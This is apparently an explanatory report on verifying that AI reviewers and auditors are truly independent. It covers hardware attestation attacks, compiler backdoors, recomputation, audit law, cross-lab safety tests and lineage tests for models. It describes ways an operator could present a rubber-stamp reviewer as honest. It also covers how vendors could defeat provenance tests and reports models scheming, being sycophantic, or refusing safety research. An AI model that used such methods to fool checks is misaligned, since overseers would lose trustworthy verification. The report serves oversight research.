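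The attack requires control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the device. A remote hacker would struggle to get both, but the operator already has control of the software and physical access. An operator could use the attack to run a reviewer that approves everything while presenting valid attestation evidence for an honest one. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, others who might get access include rogue technicians, people who tamper with parts in transit, and authorities that can compel a data centre to let them in.

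Intel (2025) responded to TEE.fail by repeating that such physical attacks are outside the scope of what its technology protects against. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. The DDRop researchers informed both companies before publishing. The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who worries about hackers and trusts the data centre, but it is not much use to an auditor who suspects the operator. Some research designs also exclude physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of generative models, does so and assumes that NVIDIA's chip is trustworthy.

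Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, doesn't expect a robust hardware fix soon, because it would require changing the processor's encryption engine. Intel has already discontinued an older consumer version that resisted these attacks, partly because of its performance. Sakurai instead proposes proving who looks after the machine. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation evidence or in the maker's certificates. An organisation that guards its machines well signs a certificate for each identifier, and the appraiser checks that the certificate and the evidence refer to the same processor. In tests on Intel processors, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

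Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD can issue cloud providers a key that identifies the provider in each report. All these schemes replace trust in the chip's physical defences with trust in an organisation's physical security and staff. If that organisation also runs the system being checked, the certificate adds nothing to independence, which is why rules that count operators are a separate test.

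### Checking a compiler with another compiler

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on one chip or one piece of software can have someone repeat the work elsewhere and compare the results. The clearest example comes from compilers, which translate human-readable source code into an executable that a machine can run.

Compilers matter to attestation because an auditor reads source code, while the processor measures an executable. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a rigged compiler could insert a backdoor into certain programs while compiling them. It would also recognise its own source code and insert the rigging into each new version of itself. Someone could find nothing wrong in the compiler's source, compile it with the rigged version and get another rigged compiler.

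David Wheeler's answer, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, is diverse double-compiling. Suppose a compiler's executable, A, supposedly comes from compiling its public source code, S, with an earlier copy of the same compiler. To test this, an auditor takes an unrelated compiler, T, and does the following:

1. Compile S with T. The result, B, contains different machine instructions from A, because T translates differently. But B is a translation of the same source code, so it should behave in the same way as an honest A.
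2. Compile S again, this time with B. If B behaves like an honest A, it should translate S exactly as an honest A would. The result, C, should therefore be identical to A, bit for bit.
3. Compare C with A.

If they match, A corresponds to S, unless T has been rigged in the same way. If they differ, either someone has tampered with A or the build includes something that varies between runs, such as the date, and the auditor has to find out which.

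The compiler T can be slow and produce inefficient output. It can even contain its own backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect this test. To pass, an attacker must have rigged both A and T in a coordinated way, and if the auditor can choose T from several unrelated compilers, the attacker must have rigged all of them. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and applied it to GCC, a large and widely used compiler. A match makes the source code worth reading, but the code could still be harmful.

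### Recomputing AI workloads on several machines

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, describes a design that applies the same principle to AI. It considers an agreement between rival states, in which an inspecting state wants to know what the other's data centres have been running. Neither side will trust the other's chips, or commercial chips that a foreign government may have compromised.

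Inspecting a chip wouldn't rule out a backdoor. Cankaya cites research that created one by changing the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon. This added no components and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. In nuclear arms control, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

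The design therefore separates recording from checking. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables compute hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting state. The data centre keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the data centre must feed the traffic they were computed from into a sealed checking facility on its own site. If the traffic doesn't match the hashes, the data centre fails the check.

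The facility contains at least three sets of machines with different suppliers, hardware and software. One side trusts one set, the other side trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. Each set repeats the recorded computation and compares its output with the recorded output. The facility releases a result only if all the sets agree, and a disagreement triggers an investigation.

The machines powerful enough to rerun a large model are too complex for anyone to vouch for, even the side that owns them. Each side therefore uses a small, simple computer to supervise a fast, untrusted one. The simple computer passes on the inputs but withholds the recorded output, so that a compromised machine can't copy it and can only produce a match by doing the computation.

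Two honest runs of a model can give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Comparing exact outputs requires a record of everything that determines that order: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. With this record, a different type of machine can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has done this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

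Checking a random sample reduces the work. If a share p of the records is false, n random checks will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 checks, the inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a false rate of 1%, whether the data centre has handled a million requests or a billion. This suits a treaty, where only a large violation matters and being caught even once has serious consequences. It is less suited to approving patches. If a single false verdict among a million would be enough to cause harm, 300 checks have only a 0.03% chance of finding it, so the project would have to recompute every verdict that matters.

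A mismatch can also happen by accident, such as when a stray particle flips a bit in memory, and an operator that cheated can always claim this is what happened. Cankaya leaves largely open how to tell cheating from malfunction, and presents the whole design as a working draft for others to criticise. Cryptography may eventually make the extra machines unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but in one test that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 803 seconds on a data-centre chip.

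Recomputation can be used alongside attestation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat security features on chips as one of six layers of verification, with network devices, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies as the others. They think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with these features. They also expect that, until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could get around both on-chip features and the external devices.

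### Why different machines work so well here

Diversity gave only modest protection to the programs and panels of judges in the previous section. It works much better for compilers and recomputation because the right answer is fixed. The same weights, input and order of arithmetic have only one correct output, and every honest machine will produce it. A false output goes undetected only if every machine produces it, so one honest machine is enough to expose it.

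Two machines with unrelated faults will also almost never produce the same wrong output, because a 256-bit output has about 10⁷⁷ wrong values. By contrast, a yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong value, so two judges who are both wrong always agree. If two wrong 256-bit outputs do match, they almost certainly have a common cause, such as shared code, a shared backdoor or deliberate coordination. That is why Cankaya wants separate suppliers and as little common code as possible.

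Difficulty is also less likely to cause shared failures among machines that repeat a computation. The 48 agent-written programs that Ron and colleagues tested often failed together where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Machines that repeat a computation follow the same exact instructions and don't have to interpret a specification. The arithmetic is no harder for a chip when the question about a patch is subtle.

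But recomputation reproduces honest mistakes along with correct answers. If a reviewer model overlooks a bug, it will overlook the same bug on every honest machine, whoever made the chips. Catching that mistake requires a verifier that judges the patch differently, so the two outputs can no longer be expected to match exactly. A disagreement doesn't show which model is right, and the two may agree because both missed the bug.

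## Separate operators

Attestation can show which reviewer model approved a patch, but the reviewer's operator still writes its instructions, chooses what it sees and decides how often to run it. If one company runs both the reviewer and the coding agent, the people making those choices also want the patch to pass. Requiring separate operators gives those choices to someone else.

The rule stops a single manager from both giving the developers a Friday deadline and telling the reviewers to be lenient. It also aims to have the work checked by people who gain nothing when it passes. If a hacker or a bribed administrator takes over one organisation, the other may still catch the result.

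Under the verification standard IEEE 1012, as Ghanem summarises it, a verifying organisation needs technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Roughly, technical independence means that the verifier's staff didn't help to build the system and form their own view of the problem it should solve. Managerial independence means that they decide what to examine and can report their findings without the developer's approval. Financial independence means that the developer doesn't control their budget, and so can't end an awkward investigation by cutting it.

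A program can't directly detect who gives orders in a company or where the money comes from. But two systems that protect websites enforce a kind of separation in software, and they show how much software can do.

### How Chrome counts log operators

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, which is a statement signed by a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to the site's domain name. A careless or hacked authority might issue a certificate for the bank's domain to a thief, who could then impersonate the bank.

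Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible. Authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to publish the certificate. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it didn't request. An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but it is hard to do so in secret.

A dishonest log operator could sign the timestamp and never publish the certificate, so Chrome wants promises from more than one operator. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, the browser checks the timestamps inside a certificate as follows:

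1. It counts the logs. A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs timestamps from two different logs, and a longer-lived one needs three.
2. It checks the state of each log. At least one must still be in good standing, while the others may have retired since they signed.
3. It looks up who runs each log in a list that Google publishes daily. At least two of the timestamps must come from different operators.

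The third log for longer-lived certificates doesn't raise the number of parties who would have to collude. Hardenize, a website-security firm, points out that an authority and two log operators could together produce a working certificate that never appears in public. If the authority also runs one of the logs, it needs the help of only one other log operator.

Chrome treats two operators as distinct if they have separate entries in Google's list. This check is exact, but its reliability depends on the list, which is based on operators' own declarations and Google's judgement. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new operator asserts when it applies that it is organisationally independent of the existing ones, and it must tell Google if that changes. Google tests the technical behaviour of the logs and can remove any log at any time, for any reason.

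After a merger, the number of operators Chrome counts can differ from the number of companies running the logs. If a log changes hands, Google can record the earlier operator and the date of the change. Chrome then credits each timestamp to whoever ran the log when the log signed it. This keeps existing certificates working, but a certificate from before a merger still counts as having two operators after one company has taken over both logs. For new certificates, the logs count as having one operator only once Google has updated the list.

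Two operators with separate entries still count as two if they rent servers from the same cloud company. Hardenize also warns that most logs run the same code, so one serious flaw could compromise several of them, and that a government could compel every operator in its territory.

For some years, Google dealt with the shortage of operators by requiring at least one timestamp from a log it ran. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) reports that Chrome dropped this rule from April 2022. Chrome had begun auditing timestamps the year before, whichever log issued them, and this made it less important for Google to be one of the operators.

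### Checking a domain from several places

Before a certificate authority issues a certificate, it has to check that the applicant controls the domain. It might ask the applicant to put a random number on the website, and then visit the site to look for it. An attacker who diverts internet traffic can send that visit to a different server, where the attacker has put the number. But the diversion may affect only part of the internet, so a visit from elsewhere may still reach the real site.

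The CA/Browser Forum (2024), an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, proposed rules for repeating the check from several distant places. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the minimum number of remote locations has risen in steps:

| From | Remote locations | How many must confirm the authority's own result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 1 |
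| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 4 |

The locations must be at least 500 km from each other and from the authority's main one. The locations that confirm the result must lie in the territories of at least two of the five regional registries that allocate internet addresses. No location can reuse another's results, because a single poisoned answer could then spread to all of them. At present an attacker has to fool the authority's main location and at least three others.

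None of this requires different operators, so nobody has to maintain a list of them. An authority can run every location itself, on computers and network connections from one cloud company. This is reasonable because the rule is meant to protect an honest authority from diverted traffic. It gives little protection if someone takes over the shared cloud company, and none if the authority is dishonest.

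A dishonest authority could skip the remote checks, because it enforces the rule on itself and its regular audit largely excludes the computers that carry them out. Chrome, by contrast, enforces the rule about logs on the visitor's computer. The rule on remote checks also sets no limit on retries. An authority that fails to get enough confirmations can try again at once, as long as it collects new ones, so an attacker may get several chances.

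### Who chooses and pays an AI auditor

AI audits depend much more on contracts and declarations. Illinois has the most detailed American rules. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the state requires an independent audit, unlike California and New York, whose laws are otherwise similar. The requirement begins in 2028 and applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

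Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These conditions rule out arrangements such as a bonus for a clean report. But an auditor may still hope to be hired again next year, and the audit rules don't stop a dissatisfied developer from switching auditors. The Act's definitions don't include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract with the same developer would count.

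The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. There are good security reasons for these restrictions, but they give the party under audit control over the auditor's working conditions.

The audit also checks the developer largely against the developer's own rules. The Act requires each large developer to write and follow a safety framework, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied. Even a completely independent auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. The developer and the auditor share the standard used for the check, which is one of the things on Ghanem's list of what two roles can share.

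The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that companies that sign must appoint "independent external evaluators" to test their models. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

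The exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator matters because there may be few evaluators. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". Illinois requires auditors to have access to experts in the safety of frontier models, and many of these experts have probably worked for the developers. The audit report must at least list the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

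*Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes that states license verification organisations. A state would set the safety outcomes, and the licensed bodies would decide how to test for them and verify companies that volunteer. A body would lose its licence if it stopped being independent from industry. Companies that pass would get a seal of approval and possibly some protection from lawsuits. The proposal doesn't specify who pays the verifiers or what access companies must give them.

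A market of this kind could encourage companies to shop for a lenient verifier. Suppose an unsafe system has a 30% chance of passing with any one verifier, and the verifiers' verdicts are independent. A company that can apply to five verifiers has an 83% chance of at least one pass. This can happen even if every verifier is honest and independent of the company, because the company creates the bias by choosing which result to show. The state could counter this by making verifiers report every refusal.

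Software can check some of these conditions, but usually only the formal part:

| Condition | What a program can check | What still needs an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor and developer are separate | They have different entries in a company register or list of licensed verifiers | One may take orders from the other |
| Neither has a stake in the other | Their declared owners don't overlap | Owners may be hidden, and other financial ties may exist |
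| Payment doesn't depend on the result | The payment matches the fee in the contract | There may be a side agreement or a promise of future work |
| The auditor had full access | The files it saw match later copies, by their hashes | The developer may have withheld other files |
| The auditor approved the report | The digital signature is valid | The auditor may not have looked carefully |

Illinois will collect some of the data for the ownership check. From 2027, large privately held developers must file a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. If auditors had to file a list of their owners too, a program could compare the two.

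### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. The operators were really separate, because the companies are competitors and neither gains from giving the other a good report. Either might gain from giving an unfairly bad one, but each knew that the other was testing its models at the same time.

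OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, slightly better than OpenAI's o3. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), although errors by the automatic grader explained part of the gap. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions that tempt models to make things up. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming in tests for it.

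Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to help with misuse. Their help included detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in every model except o3.

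It is harder to tell how much the separation added. OpenAI had already found similar strengths in its reasoning models, and the weaknesses Anthropic identified largely matched problems OpenAI was working on. The clearest gain was that Anthropic tested some things OpenAI hadn't prioritised, such as how models behave when they have the chance to act as whistleblowers. But neither company counted the flaws that only the outsider found, and that count would be the best evidence of what a separate operator contributes.

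Using an outsider's tests also had a drawback. In one test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations that its staff had designed to make other models misbehave. The Claude models did well, but OpenAI warns that they may have weaknesses this test doesn't cover. An operator with no connection to a system may know less about where to look for its faults.

Each company also depended on the other for access, and both relaxed some safeguards so the tests could run. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked the special access shortly afterwards, following a dispute over terms of use. This didn't affect the published results, but a verifier that has to repeat its tests after every update needs access that the checked company can't withdraw.

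A government institute has less commercial interest in the outcome, but it may still share tools with the company it checks. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research. It built its test environment on Petri, a tool Anthropic had released, and compared the results with records of its own staff using Claude Code. The institute found no sabotage, although two of the models often refused to do certain safety research.

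The institute saved work by starting from Anthropic's tool, Petri, and improved it so that the models were much less likely to consider that they might be in a test. Petri is open source, so anyone can inspect it. But if its basic approach fails to reveal some kind of misbehaviour, both organisations could miss it, even though one is a government body and the other a company.

### Two organisations with the same model

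The problem is worse when the organisations share the model that does the checking. Suppose a software company uses a model to write code and hires an outside firm to review the code. The firm has its own staff, managers and budget, but its reviewer runs on the same model as the company's coding agent. Ghanem argues that the two organisations satisfy IEEE 1012 but have the same blind spots. The same could happen if they separately fine-tune the same base model or train their own models on the same public text. A firm may not know that it shares a base model with its client if the vendor hides this.

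If the verifier's model, instructions and inputs stay the same, changing who employs its staff doesn't change which of the coding agent's errors the verifier misses, so the joint failure rate stays the same too.

For most of the standard's history, using a separate organisation meant that different people did the thinking. People can make related mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found with 27 programs, but no two engineers are copies of each other. Two organisations can now use exact copies of the same AI reviewer. Ghanem suggests that systems built on the same model will fail together across building, defending and testing software, but he treats this as a hypothesis because nobody has measured all three together.

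Organisational separation is still useful because it was meant to address people's incentives. Ghanem agrees that the IEEE conditions "retain their value" for human reviewers. They also matter when the reviewer is a model, because people decide how to run it and what to do with its verdict. In the previous section's example, an operator who ran the reviewer 20 times had an 88% chance of getting a bad patch approved. An outside firm that doesn't care whether the patch passes can run the same model once, which cuts the chance to 10%. The firm can also publish a bad result that the developer's own staff might have to keep quiet.

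The remaining 10% comes from the model itself, and changing the operator won't reduce it. Hiring an outside firm also doesn't always remove the single point of compromise. If both organisations send their work to a model on the vendor's servers, they share an operator. The vendor can change or stop both systems, and an employee or hacker there could tamper with both at once. Each organisation could avoid this by running a downloaded copy of the model on its own machines. The operators would then be fully separate, but the two reviewers would still make the same mistakes.

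## Testing whether two models share a lineage

If a vendor doesn't disclose what its model is based on, an outside firm can end up reviewing a client's code with a relative of the client's own model. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the model's quality to a "continued pretraining run", which means further training of an existing model on a large amount of text, but didn't name the existing model.

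Cursor's tool used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that a developer discovered this within hours by passing the tool's internet traffic through a program that displayed each request. One request included a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor confirmed the connection, and one of its founders said that failing to mention it was a mistake. In a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot confirmed that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

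Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5's weights, but the two models have different names and come from different companies. If a project used Kimi K2.5 to write patches and Composer 2 to review them, a rule that required different vendors would accept the pair. The lineage behind a product name can also change. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 is based on Kimi K2.5 too, but that Cursor is now training new models from scratch, so a later Composer may have no Kimi ancestry.

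Ancestry alone doesn't show how similar two models still are. A Cursor executive said the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names the base model, describes the rest as further training on text that was mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training reinforces whatever led to good solutions. That much new training may have changed many of the model's errors.

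The developer was also lucky, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2. The name in a request is also just another label that the vendor can change, so researchers have looked for signs of lineage that are harder to change, in a model's weights and behaviour.

### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a network's hidden units, the thousands of intermediate values that a layer computes, have no natural order. Swapping units 5 and 900, along with the weights into and out of each, does not change the model's output.

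Before training, a model's weights are random numbers, so every order of its units is equally likely. Ordinary training methods treat all units alike, so training was equally likely to produce the finished model with its units shuffled. An auditor can make as many of these shuffled copies as needed without training anything.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, leaves the units where they are. If model B is a fine-tuned version of model A, B's unit 5 will still resemble A's unit 5. To test whether A and B share a lineage, the auditor does the following:

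1. Measure how similar A's weights are to B's, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure the similarity again. Repeat this until there are, say, 99 shuffled copies.
3. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as the real A is. Add one, then divide by the number of copies plus one. The result is the p-value.

If A and B started from independent random weights, the real A and its 99 reordered copies are equally likely to be the most similar to B, so the real A has a 1% chance of ranking first. If B descends from A, the real A should be more similar to B than any of the copies, which gives a p-value of 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a match at least this close if the two models were independent.

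A much smaller p-value would require a huge number of copies, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. They pair each unit in A with a unit in B so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then check whether the paired units come in the same order in both models. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle. A random shuffle of only ten units would put every unit in its original place about once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units.

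Zhu and colleagues tried this permutation test on 21 public models with the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama models. According to public documentation, 69 of the 210 possible pairs share a lineage and 141 don't. The shortcut gave p-values of around 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less for all 69 related pairs. When they compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.98.

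The test still worked on Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. Comparing the models' outputs was less reliable. CodeLlama also descends from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

### When a vendor disguises the weights

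A vendor that wants to hide a model's origin can fine-tune the model and then shuffle its hidden units. Shuffling takes almost no compute, leaves the output unchanged and defeats the permutation test. The test also requires both models to have the same architecture, so it can't compare a model with a pruned version of it, which has fewer units or layers.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a matching test that allows for both. It relies on how certain layers work in many current language models. Each hidden unit in these layers multiplies a "gate" value by an "up" value, and each value comes from its own set of weights. Anyone who moves a unit apparently has to move both sets together, or the model's output changes.

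The auditor pairs A's units with B's twice, once by their gate values and once by their up values, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If the vendor has shuffled B's units, both pairings change in the same way, so they still agree. For unrelated models, the two pairings should agree only by chance.

The matching test gives no exact p-value, because Zhu and colleagues have no proof that its results for unrelated models are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be. In practice, the results were spread almost evenly for the 141 unrelated pairs and were practically zero for every related pair. Zhu and colleagues also tried to defeat the test by taking Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2, and retraining each of the 32 relevant layers from scratch, one at a time. The test still detected the relationship every time. It could also identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta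 had probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Both tests need the weights of both models, and a customer who reaches a model only through a product doesn't have them. A vendor could let an auditor run the test on its premises, but then the auditor has to know that customers get the same model. Attestation could help. If the evidence for a reviewer's verdict contains the hash of its model file, the auditor can compare it with the hash of the file tested for lineage.

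### Tests that need only queries or text

Without the weights, an auditor has to look for signs of shared lineage in the two models' outputs. It is hard to decide how much similarity indicates shared lineage, because unrelated models often give the same answer.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use unrelated models as a baseline for testing whether one model was derived from another. They send the suspect model and its possible parent many short random prompts and count how often the two produce the same next token. They choose prompts with no obvious continuation, because almost any model would complete "To be or not to" the same way. They then compare the suspect with several unrelated control models in the same way. They conclude that the suspect and the possible parent are related only if the two agree significantly more often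 than the suspect does with every control.

On two collections totaling more than 600 small models (at most 4 billion parameters each), 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the vendor isn't trying to evade the test, for example by adding noise to the output.

Ordinary differences in how people set up a model can also hide a relationship. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) ran this test on pairs in which the possible parent received plain text while many suspects received the same prompts in a chat format. The test's AUC, the probability that it scores a related pair higher than an unrelated one, was 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. When every model received plain text, the AUC was 0.99.

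Zhang and colleagues' own method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions, where the wording of the answer matters less. From 3,000 questions, it selects 40 for which the possible parent confidently chooses the same wrong option, even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model rarely does. The auditor then asks the suspect the 40 questions, with the options in several orders, and counts how often it chooses the parent's wrong option.

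In one example, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated model matched the parent on 10. On 40 random questions, the counts were 32 and 21. The selected questions are good evidence of lineage because they are unusual, so 39 in 40 greatly overstates how often the parent and the fine-tuned model would share a mistake in ordinary work.

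Across 770 pairs, Stemma had an AUC of 0.97. With its threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 88% of related pairs. It needs the parent's token probabilities to select the questions, but it needs only text from the suspect. Like Nikolić and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues assume the vendor isn't trying to evade the test. The questions come mainly from one public set, so a vendor could train its model to answer that set differently.

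*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) describes a test that looks for traces of the order in which the parent model learned its training data. Models tend to retain recent examples better than older ones. If the developer shuffled the data before training, a descendant should predict the later examples better than the earlier ones, because it inherits what the parent retained, but an unrelated model should not.

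The auditor takes a sample of the parent's training examples, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculates the correlation between those probabilities and the examples' positions in the parent's training order. Because that order was random, the p-value is exact. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, and obtained a p-value of at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases.

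Other versions of the test use only text, for cases where the auditor can't query the suspect model. One counts phrases that the text shares with earlier and later parts of the training data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred tokens, but the auditor has to retrain the parent several times on the last part of its data, such as the final 1%, in a different order each time. If the text comes from a descendant, the original parent should assign it a higher probability than the retrained copies do. An exact p-value for this version would require retraining many copies.

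These tests work even if the method and the training data are public. But they require the parent's training data in its original order, which the developer of a closed model may refuse to supply.

| Test | Access to the suspect model | What else the auditor needs | Does it assume a vendor who isn't evading it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | Weights of the other model, with the same architecture | Yes: shuffling the units defeats it |
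| Matching test (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | Weights of the other model | No, but it gives no exact p-value |
| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers to prompts | Answers from the possible parent and from control models | Yes |
| Multiple-choice questions (Zhang and colleagues) | Answers to prompts | Token probabilities from the possible parent | Yes |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or text alone | The parent's training data in order | It doesn't rely on secrecy, though further training can weaken the signal |

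### Models that learned from another model's answers

The permutation test leaves a large gap for anyone who wants an independent verifier, because it can miss distillation. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, regardless of later training. By this definition, a model that a company trained from fresh random weights entirely on Kimi K2.5's answers would be independent of Kimi. The test would correctly give a high p-value, even though the new model might have picked up many of Kimi's habits.

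Two models can have no shared lineage under this definition even if they were trained almost identically. In one of their experiments, they trained two models with the same architecture, dataset and method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Their tests found no shared lineage, as intended. The definition is useful for finding out who copied whose weights, but an auditor looking for a verifier with different blind spots would be unlikely to choose this pair.

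Other researchers define shared lineage differently. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, count distilled models as related. Several papers from 2026 try to detect distillation.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, identify which teacher a student model was distilled from by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from each possible teacher and measure how much more probability the student assigns to them than the earlier version does. The teacher whose answers show the largest increase is the most likely source. The earlier version is needed because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict. The method picked the right one of four teachers for all 19 students, but for only 2 of them when it used the student's probabilities alone.

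The method also identified DeepSeek-R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven publicly released models that Rawat and colleagues tested. But its accuracy fell to zero when they hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the working it writes before its final answer. Many closed models show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so an auditor may not be able to get the text the method needs.

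Picking the most likely teacher is also easier than deciding whether there was one. To decide that, Rawat and colleagues set a threshold on the gap between the two best candidates. The threshold was right 86% of the time on their own students but only 54% of the time on the public models. Setting a new threshold using other students of the same teacher raised the latter figure to 93%. When the teacher was absent from the calibration data, accuracy on the group's own students was about 61%. The experiments assume a single teacher and distillation as the last stage of training, and many commercial models may fit neither assumption.

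Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, obtain a p-value by building their own comparison group. They trained 50 models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers that didn't come from the teacher, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. The two groups didn't overlap, and the method detected every distilled suspect without a false alarm. With 50 independent models, though, the p-value can't go below about 0.02.

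Training a hundred comparison models as large as leading systems would be very expensive. The method also assumes that the auditor has questions the suspect trained on, perhaps from the teacher's records of customer queries, and that the suspect had the same training procedure as the comparison models. A developer hiding distillation is unlikely to disclose the questions or the procedure.

The teacher's developer can prepare for a lineage test in advance by watermarking the teacher's text. A watermark uses a secret key to influence which words a model picks, in a pattern that readers can't notice. A student trained on the text picks up a faint trace of the pattern. According to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026.

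Chang and colleagues' detector compares the suspect's text with text that the teacher produces under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. If the suspect never learned from the watermarked text, the real key has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the closest match. The researchers tested the detector on 1,200 students for each of several watermark settings. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of students with the easiest setting and 45% with the hardest.

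The detector works only if the student trained mostly on watermarked text. In tests with the hardest setting, it did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples carried the watermark. Further training on other data can also hide the trace. After students trained on general reasoning examples, detection fell to chance even with the easiest setting. Detection also depends on testing the student on the subject it learned from the teacher. Of 100 students that had learned mathematics from the teacher, the detector flagged all 100 on similar problems, but only five on coding questions and one on general chat, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

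### Why a high p-value doesn't prove independence

A very low p-value in the permutation test is strong evidence of shared lineage, because independent models would almost never match so closely. The p-value is valid no matter how the vendor trained model B, provided that model A's training treated all units alike. The test doesn't show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third, but this hardly matters for independence.

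A high p-value has several possible explanations. The models may be independent. The vendor may have shuffled the units after fine-tuning, or distilled one model from the other. In a query-based test, further training may have weakened the signal, or the auditor may have used the wrong prompt format.

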